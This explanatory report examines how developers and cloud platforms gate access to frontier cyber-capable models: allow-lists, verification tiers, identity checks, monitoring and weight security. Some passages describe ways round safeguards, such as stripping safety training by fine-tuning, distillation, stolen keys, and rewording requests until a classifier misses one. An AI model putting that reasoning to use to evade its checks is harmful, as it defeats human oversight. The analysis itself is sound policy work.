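# How effective are access restrictions on frontier AI models released through cloud platforms?

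## What does it mean to restrict access to a model in the cloud?

An access restriction on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a rule about who may use the model, together with the checks that enforce the rule. Such restrictions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop these models, and customers usually send requests to a model over the internet rather than holding a copy. The requests go through the developer's own interface or through a cloud platform. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, runs models and sells its own customers access to them.

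Most hosted models are open to anyone who signs up and pays, within the countries the developer serves. In a gated release, whatever the developer calls it, only approved customers may use the model. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began offering Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws, this way in April 2026. According to the AWS announcement, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), only organisations on an initial allow-list could use it. A model that finds flaws can help people break into software as well as repair it, so the developer tries to give access first to people who repair it. Whether that works depends on how well the developer can tell the two groups apart and how soon someone else offers the same capability without restricting access.

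### Why a provider can restrict a hosted model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a provider hosts the model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A customer's program sends a request with a credential that identifies an account, and the provider's system checks whether that account may use the model. Filters may inspect the request and then the answer, and the provider may keep a record of the exchange. The provider can refuse the request at any point before it returns the answer, and it can close the account later.

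For example, Anthropic requires customers to allow human review of their prompts before they can use Claude Fable 5, a broadly available model, on Bedrock. Customers allow this by switching on a setting. According to AWS's *Data retention*, if the setting is off, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error.

The theory behind restricting access this way comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which treats a model as both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use. Hosting the model lets a developer offer use of the tool without releasing the file. Shevlane argued that developers who can only choose which information to publish have no good option, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology well also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published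 the model but withheld the code that produces text. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a provider that hosts a model can still monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model after release. The provider can do none of this to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The copy's safety training is also weak protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid it in Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The remaining restriction is the licence, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, judge licence terms hard to enforce. They cite an allegation that Meta's models were used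 for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Hosting a model has its own weaknesses. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples. The provider could at least detect this and stop it. Customers also receive the model's answers, and one who collects enough of them can use them to train another model, a practice known as distillation. Shevlane mentioned query quotas as a check, but a per-account quota is much less of a constraint on someone with many accounts.

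### From staged release to structured access

The idea of withholding a language model for safety goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes, and published only the smallest. The company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August and the full 1.5-billion model after nine months. Four research institutions got the larger models early, under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

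How much time OpenAI gained is debatable. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 during those months. One of them decided not to publish, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. They monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, and they added that states and sophisticated criminals are harder to monitor. That finding is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous, and it comes from the company that made the decision.

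OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it could not withdraw the model once people had it. Shevlane therefore classed the release as selective disclosure and reserved the term "structured access" for the approach OpenAI took with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI kept the GPT-3 weights and let approved users send requests through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another. It sorted uses into those it considered safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane noted that OpenAI also had commercial motives, and such motives have played a part in most access restrictions since.

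In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Gating, or restricting who gets access, is a separate choice from the level. A developer can open a cloud model to the public or gate a downloadable one. Solaiman thought gates on downloads were unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles, and noted that developers also cannot fully monitor whether users share logins or screens. Solaiman still saw some value in gates because they make sharing harder.

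Solaiman and Shevlane both addressed the complaint that access restrictions concentrate power. Solaiman counted this among the most prominent arguments for wide access, because otherwise a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, decide who may use and study the technology. Shevlane replied that an open release lets each user use the model but gives them no say over how others use it, and that regulators or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. That reply depends on outside bodies actually making those decisions, so the complaint still holds where a developer draws up its own allow-list and answers to nobody for it.

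### What each party can see

The chain of access to a frontier model in the cloud can include up to five parties, none of which sees all of it: the developer, the cloud platform, the business customer, the contractors who work inside that customer's systems, and the end users of whatever the customer builds.

A model developer holds the account records for its own interface and, subject to its retention terms, can examine the traffic. It sees much less on a cloud platform. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts run by the Bedrock team, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it sees no logs, prompts or answers. Amazon is describing its own product, and it sells confidentiality, but the description is specific enough to be a commitment.

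The data-sharing rule for the most capable models on Bedrock has changed. In the summer of 2026, customers had to opt in to sharing data with the developer to use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described that setting as permission for Bedrock to keep the data and pass it on. By November, AWS called the setting a legacy one and said it shares no content with developers. For the Fable models, Amazon now keeps prompts and answers itself for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps only the traffic flagged by an automated classifier for most OpenAI models. So Amazon itself does the monitoring on Bedrock, though Google and Microsoft may arrange things differently on their platforms.

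Who monitors a model's use matters because a single exchange reveals little. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic justifies retention on the grounds that the most sophisticated misuse spreads across many tasks, sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds that some attempted misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, which are difficult to spot without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. A person who splits a job between Anthropic's interface and Bedrock, or between two clouds, may therefore leave no single party with enough of it to recognise.

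Large customers have pushed for the developer to see even less. Under the scheme that Anthropic began to roll out in November 2026, the customer stores its logs in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data. It sends the customer a detailed alert and also alerts Anthropic, without giving Anthropic access to the underlying data. This design is sensible when a thief has taken the customer's key, but much weaker when the customer is misusing the model, since the customer then decides how to respond to the alert. Metz also wrote that OpenAI is testing a method that would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them.

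The cloud platform knows an account and a contact address, but only the business customer knows who is using the account. AWS holds the customer responsible for what its end users submit. If Amazon suspects a violation, it sends questions to the account's email address, and it may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not reply. A case from India illustrates how much this can leave unknown about who uses a model. Data Ingenious, an email software company in Jaipur, announced in November 2026 that it had access to Mythos 5.2, and its chief executive wrote that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers". The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) pointed out that the company did not specify who on its staff could use the model. Nothing in this suggests a breach, but Anthropic's programme verifies organisations,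 which is a large task when a company has, by its own count, more than 3,500 employees.

### Admission, safeguards and the security of the weights

Public debate about restricted models tends to conflate three kinds of control, though any one can fail while the other two work. Admission controls determine who may call the model. Safeguards limit what an admitted user can get from it, through refusal training, classifiers that block certain requests, and monitoring. Weight security keeps anyone from copying the model file off the servers.

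Anthropic's paired releases show fairly clearly the difference between restricting who can use a model and restricting what it will do. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, and its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions calls them two configurations of one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in the November 2026 pair, Fable 5.2 is broadly available but blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 apply to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that others do not get.

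The restriction therefore applies to a set of permissions, while the model itself is on general sale. Someone who can defeat Fable's classifiers has little need to get onto the Mythos list. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted model, without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only through Claude Security, a more restricted tool that scans code for flaws.

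Weight security is the least visible of the three, and its failures are the hardest to repair. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only in hosted form, planning to publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, after which it no longer mattered whom the company had admitted. An outsider with a borrowed login has the model only until someone closes the account. News of "unauthorised access" to a frontier model can refer to leaked weights, a borrowed login, or an approved customer who persuaded the model to answer requests it was meant to refuse, and the remedies for these have almost nothing in common.

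### Four yardsticks for a gate

Asking whether a gate "works" invites confusion, because people want different things from it. Four yardsticks keep the answers apart.

- **Exclusion** is the share of unwanted users whom the gate keeps out.
- **Inclusion** is the share of intended users who get in.
- **Lead time** is the number of days before comparable capability is available without the gate, whether from a rival, from an open-weight model or from the developer's own general release.
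- **Harm prevented** is the damage that would have occurred without the gate, minus the damage that occurs with it.

Exclusion, inclusion, lead time and harm prevented are all hard to measure. Measuring exclusion requires counting every unwanted user who tried to get access, including those who succeeded unnoticed. The number of closed accounts is not enough, since a high number can mean either good detection or many intruders. Inclusion depends on whom the developer meant to serve. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that outside researchers could not use Mythos Preview and had to use public models instead, which is a failure of inclusion only if the developer meant to serve them. Lead time depends on what counts as "comparable", and two tests of the same pair of models may give different dates. Measuring harm prevented requires estimating events that did not happen.

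The measures can also give opposite results. In an invented example, a developer wants to give 200 hospital security teams a model that finds software flaws. Another 1,000 groups want the model but should not have it. Only five of those groups have the skill to break into a hospital with it, and each would do so once, if admitted, before a comparable model becomes freely available on day 45. The strict gate requires extensive company records, which small hospitals cannot produce and skilled groups can forge. The looser gate requires fewer records but ties every login to a physical device, so forged records and stolen passwords are of little use.

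| Invented figures | Strict gate | Looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted groups that get in | 10 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Exclusion | 99% | 90% |
| Hospital teams that get in | 40 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Inclusion | 20% | 90% |
| Lead time | 45 days | 45 days |
| Skilled groups that get in | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Harm prevented | 1 break-in | 4 break-ins |

The strict gate lets in a tenth as many intruders but prevents only a quarter as many break-ins. These proportions differ because exclusion gives every unwanted group equal weight, while harm does not. Lead time is the same in both columns because in this example it depends on what competitors release, not on how well the developer checks its customers. The value of that lead time differs a good deal between the gates. Under the strict gate, 40 hospitals have 45 days to find and repair their flaws, and the other 160 have none. From day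 45, neither gate holds back any of the five skilled groups, so a hospital's protection against them depends on what it repaired before then.

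## How do developers choose who may use a restricted model?

A developer can choose the customers for a restricted model, or publish conditions and let customers apply. Anthropic chose the users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By October it was taking applications for that model's successors, including from individuals with a paid subscription and a government photo ID. After admitting a customer, Anthropic relies on contract terms and monitoring to prevent misuse. OpenAI uses most of the same methods but combines them differently.

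### Invitation and the allow-list

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but there was no application form for anyone else. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quoted Anthropic's documentation as calling access "invitation-only".

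In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations and described its selection test more precisely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners Anthropic estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The test therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's own estimate of how much damage an attack on the partner would do. That favours companies whose software is widely used, which makes sense if the aim is to get the most repairs from a short list of partners. A company can pass this test and still have careless staff, so new partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access. The announcement did not list those requirements.

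Partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, secure employees' devices and run penetration tests. It also asked them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens afterwards. Tokens are the word fragments that providers count to measure use.

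Anthropic hardly needed documents to verify the identity of a company as well known as Cisco, but a list of organisations doesn't show who at each one uses the model. The list was also very short, with about 200 partners. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The partners make up at most 0.1% of that number, so by the company's own estimate, invitation-only access did badly on inclusion.

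### From the account to the classifier

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered requests that were blocked on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

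Anthropic had just called it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. It's unlikely that the company solved this problem in seven days, and it seems to have given up much of the precision in Fable 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the model as blocking "dual-use cyber work", which includes a good deal of what defenders do. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* puts the share of sessions that trigger the switch to Opus at under 5%, but that is an average across all users, and the share must be far higher for people who work on security all day.

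With Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided once whether to give each organisation access, and nobody else could send the model a request. Since the paired release, anyone who signs up for Fable 5 can send requests to the same underlying model, and a classifier has to screen each one, mainly by its text. A request to test a server for weaknesses may read the same whether it comes from the server's owner or from an intruder.

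Screening each request separately also gives an attacker many chances. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000 and that attempts are independent. Someone who rewords a request 2,000 times has about an 86% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.999^2000). If Anthropic closes the account after 50 attempts, the chance is about 5%, but the attacker can open another account and get 50 more. A real attack is harder than this because it usually takes many answers. Still, a public model with a good classifier also needs some control over accounts.

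Anthropic has kept the pairing, apart from an interruption in June when a US government directive suspended access to both models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. Mythos 5.2 followed by late November, priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is about a third of the price planned for Mythos Preview, so cost now excludes fewer people.

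Since August, Anthropic has also offered some customers the results of Mythos without direct use of the model. Anthropic reasons that a malicious user can steer a model only by giving it instructions. A security product can run Mythos in the background on a fixed task and give the user a list of patches, so the user cannot ask for an exploit. This lowers the risk, but the user still learns where the flaws are from the suggested fixes. Anthropic's own scanning tool is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository.

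### Application to a trusted access programme

Because Fable's classifiers also block defenders, Anthropic needs a way to exempt them. Its Cyber Verification Program, which began in April 2026, at first only loosened the safeguards on less capable models. A security researcher wrote in the practitioner's newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked some work in the morning and Anthropic approved an application the same afternoon. Such quick approval is convenient for honest researchers but leaves little time to check much more than an applicant's name.

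On 6 October Anthropic extended the programme to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
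| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members, whom Anthropic chose by invitation, move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews each new applicant for that tier together with the US government.

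Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. For Red Team Access, a penetration-testing firm must supply one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar document. A company's internal red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must show a security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers records it can look up independently and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot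 usually isn't enough.

These requirements should stop most people who invent a security firm to get access. They are less useful against a real firm with bad intentions, because certificates and CVE credits are evidence of skill, which a capable attacker also has. Because Anthropic can't observe intent when someone applies, it can only make applications hard to fake and ensure that applicants have something to lose.

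Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, limits on outbound network traffic and devices that the organisation controls. An attestation is the customer's own statement, so Anthropic learns of a false one only if it investigates or something goes wrong. Anthropic enforces a few of the rules in software. In its developer console, a workspace doesn't become active for Red Team Access until the customer turns off API keys, the reusable credentials that thieves can copy. If an organisation exceeds its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

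Anthropic has wide discretion to refuse applicants. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic considers the nature of an organisation's work, whether it can confirm the organisation's identity, and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a government compels access to them. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic gives no thresholds for them, and a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether it failed for lack of documents or because of the country it works in.

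Anthropic's own descriptions also differ on who can use its restricted models. On its product page, Mythos 5.2 is for "vetted organizations". Under the programme's rules, however, an individual researcher on a Pro plan can apply for Defense Access, every tier includes Mythos models, and Pro users pay for them with usage credits. The rules are more detailed and more recent than the product page. If they describe actual practice, a model class that only invited organisations could use in April was open by December to individuals who pass an identity check and describe their security work convincingly. Defense Access still leaves the safeguards against more offensive work in place.

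### Identity verification

Anthropic began asking some ordinary customers for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the customer shows a government-issued photo ID to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

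It is much less clear which users must verify their identity. Anthropic mentions access to "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks on its platform, and other safety and compliance measures as occasions for a check. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that the company had not specified which uses trigger one. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program clearly do have to verify their identity, and those who apply for an organisation must add its legal name, address and registration number. Leaving the other triggers vague makes them harder to avoid, but it also prevents outsiders from working out what proportion of users Anthropic has checked.

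A customer who passes the check can still lose the account. Anthropic's reasons for a ban include repeated policy violations, opening an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. Juro Osawa reported in The Information that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after Anthropic announced the checks. The co-founder didn't know whether the two events were connected. He switched to OpenAI's Codex, which barred customers in the same countries but did not then require identification. In this one case, losing access inconvenienced the user for a weekend.

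Identity verification shows that a person presented a matching identity document on a particular day. It doesn't tell Anthropic whom the person works for or who will use the account later, so a willing person can pass the check for someone who isn't eligible. Where Anthropic asks for documents, the check does help against repeated attempts to get past a classifier, because a banned user needs another person's documents or a very good forgery to come back.

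### Contract terms and monitoring after admission

Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. An organisation that wants to use Claude for its customers' security needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff run the model and customers receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. For example, Data Ingenious, the Indian email firm with access to Mythos 5.2, may use the model to secure its own software under any tier, but needs a further approval to run it for a customer.

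Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Terms like these give it grounds to remove a customer and perhaps to sue. They probably influence how a bank or a listed software company behaves, but they have almost no effect on someone who joined under a false name.

Anthropic would find out about a breach through monitoring. The programme requires human review of automated safety flags unless a customer has an exemption, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. By default, it keeps the prompts and outputs of Mythos models for 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Thirty days is enough to investigate an alert, but if a victim discovers a break-in three months later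 and nothing in the original traffic raised a flag, the data would usually have been deleted.

The programme's original application form, in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store prompts or answers. The later rules admit such organisations if they have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models, and let them keep zero retention while they work with reduced safeguards. These may well be the customers Anthropic trusts most, but someone who stole a login from one of them would face fewer restrictions than the public does and leave less of a record.

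### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began by taking applications through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which started in February 2026 with automated identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April the company added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers introduced in August under the name Daybreak, together with a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The August launch came days after OpenAI had delayed its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

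Astra is now available with standard safeguards, and OpenAI restricts its cyber functions by tier. This is how OpenAI described the arrangement in November 2026:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
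| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass identity verification and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. Existing individual users had until 1 October to get one. A stolen password is useless without the key, but the owner can still lend out the account. Red is for approved organisations, which must pass stronger verification. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a thief would have to work from inside the customer's network.

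UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced cyber tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5%, and Daybreak Blue raised that only to 2%. If the figures are right, an impostor who gets into Blue gains almost no help with advanced attacks, so it matters much more how carefully OpenAI vets organisations for Red. The tests measured how often the models complied when asked, so they don't show how well the standard safeguards hold up against someone determined to get round them.

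OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from reselling access or passing it on to their own customers. It runs a separate partner scheme for security firms, and *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that access to the models stays with the partner. The scheme is similar to Anthropic's managed service. The companies differ more in how they treat individuals. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's most capable cyber model with some safeguards loosened, but can't normally get the equivalent from OpenAI. Anthropic's approach gives more legitimate researchers access, at a greater risk of admitting people who would misuse the model.

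Vetting customers also doesn't prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues something its user did not intend. An honest customer who passes vetting can still set off an attack this way. OpenAI acknowledged this danger in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, which said that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment".

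### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. These frameworks would be the natural place to explain why a given set of access controls is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

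Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. The scoring also involved judgement. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal on which one of them was lead author. The evaluation dates from December 2025, before Glasswing and Daybreak existed, so it isn't evidence of whether either programme works.

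In a complete framework, a company would state the most risk it will accept, name a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, and say how well its controls must perform once that sign appears. For a gated release, it might set the maximum share of false applicants it could admit and explain why that share is tolerable. All 12 companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Without a defined limit, there is no agreed point at which a gate has failed. Anthropic can report that it has tightened its checks, and OpenAI that it has added a hardware key, but neither has said how many mistakes would be too many.

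The frameworks also leave the companies to judge themselves. Most of the 12 used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Toh and Jain add that developers' frameworks cover what the developer must do as a model becomes more capable but give little guidance on who may then use it. Their own proposal is for independent bodies to set access tiers. So far, the law relies mainly on the companies' own promises. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but a violation would be hard to show if the framework promises only to admit "appropriate" customers.

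## What do cloud platforms check before they serve a restricted model?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models through other companies' cloud platforms as well as directly, so they partly depend on those companies to enforce their access rules. KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* cites Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which says that 47% of the company's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's platforms. Cloud companies usually keep a share of such sales. That figure predates the Mythos models, but it gives an idea of how much business a developer might lose by keeping a model off cloud platforms.

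Cloud platforms check very little before serving most models. AWS customers used to activate each model manually. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), the company dropped that step in October 2025 and gave customers immediate access to the models it hosts. A gated release adds an allow-list but changes little else.

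### One request to Mythos Preview on Bedrock

Suppose an analyst at a payments company wants to use Mythos Preview to search the company's code for flaws. Anthropic has admitted the company to Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme, and the company already uses AWS. The analyst's request must pass six checks, though Amazon's servers may not run them in the order given here.

AWS checks the standing of the company's account. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the account needs a valid payment method. AWS may also adjust an account's usage limits based on its payment history or fraudulent use. These checks show that somebody can pay, but they can't show who opened the account or who controls it now, so a reseller with a false company name and a working card could pass them.

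Anthropic usually asks new users of its other Claude models on Bedrock to fill in a form with their company name, website, industry and intended use. AWS grants access as soon as they submit it, so the form creates a record but doesn't delay access for a review. Mythos users never see the form, because AWS waives it on the bedrock-mantle endpoint (an address to which programs send requests). According to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, that is the only endpoint that serves the model. AWS therefore relies on whatever Anthropic learned about the payments company before selecting it for access.

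The company must also accept the developer's licence. AWS treats the first call to another company's model as acceptance and subscribes the account in the background. The employee who makes that call needs permission to buy through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for other companies' software, but colleagues can then call the model without it. An engineer may therefore have accepted Anthropic's terms for everyone without opening them. AWS advises companies that want to read a licence first to block the model until they have done so. AWS can record acceptance but can't tell whether anyone at the company intends to follow the terms.

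The allow-list is the only one of the six checks that depends on a judgement about the customer. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and AWS applies that choice to customer accounts. When Mythos Preview launched, AWS account teams contacted the organisations on the list. A customer's program can query Bedrock for a model's status, which covers the licence agreement, authorisation, entitlement and region separately. An allow-list entry presumably changes the authorisation or the entitlement. AWS can't tell from the list whether Anthropic misjudged a company or whether someone else has taken over an approved company's account.

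AWS then enforces the customer's own permissions, which are rules the payments company's administrators write about which employees and programs may call which models. Companies can either ban particular models, which means updating the ban whenever a new model appears, or block every model except those they name. On its security blog, AWS recommends the second method as more practical. AWS can't tell whether a rule is sensible, so if the administrators let all 400 engineers call every model, all 400 can call Mythos Preview once the company is on the allow-list.

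AWS then checks the hosting region, the data-centre location where it runs the model. Mythos Preview ran only in Northern Virginia. In Amazon's sample program, the customer chooses that region by typing its name, "us-east-1", in one line of code, and an analyst in Singapore can type the same line. The check confirms that the model is available in the named region, so it can't show where the analyst is.

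A request that passes the platform's checks then reaches the model's own safeguards. These respond mainly to the text of the request, so they can't verify that the code the model is given belongs to the payments company.

### The person behind the account

AWS verifies a credential that the company created, but none of the six checks identifies the analyst using it. A contractor who borrows the analyst's laptop sends requests with the same credential.

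One person can do a lot with such a credential. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that an analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems across 138 code repositories in 12 days. Booz Allen estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Both companies benefit from a high estimate, and the analyst had the system owners' consent. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, an allow-list of about 200 organisations is a poor guide to how many people could do serious damage with the model.

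Access requirements can also cover the type of credential a customer uses. Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys before they can use its Red Team tier in its own developer console. By contrast, Amazon's instructions for Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, tell customers to start by creating a long-term API key. Both models are older than the Red Team tier, however, and Anthropic may have stricter requirements for Red Team customers on Bedrock.

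### Hosting regions and sovereign clouds

A hosting region determines where the computing happens. Customers care about this for speed and for legal reasons, such as a rule that patient records must stay in the European Union. People sometimes mistake a hosting region for a restriction on where users can be, partly because cloud companies and developers both use "region" to mean several things.

Bedrock can handle a request in three ways. In-region processing keeps it in one location. Geographic cross-region routing lets AWS send it to any of several locations within an area such as the United States or the EU. Global routing lets AWS process it anywhere in the world that has capacity. Mythos Preview allowed only in-region processing, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is available with all three. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million input tokens in long requests cost $20 with global routing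 and $22 with either of the narrower options.

Routing also affects monitoring. If AWS retains a prompt for abuse detection, it stores the prompt where it processed the request, which may not be the country the customer sent it from. Customers also set retention preferences separately for each region. A setting made in Virginia doesn't apply in Frankfurt, so a company with offices in several places can easily have different records of its use in each.

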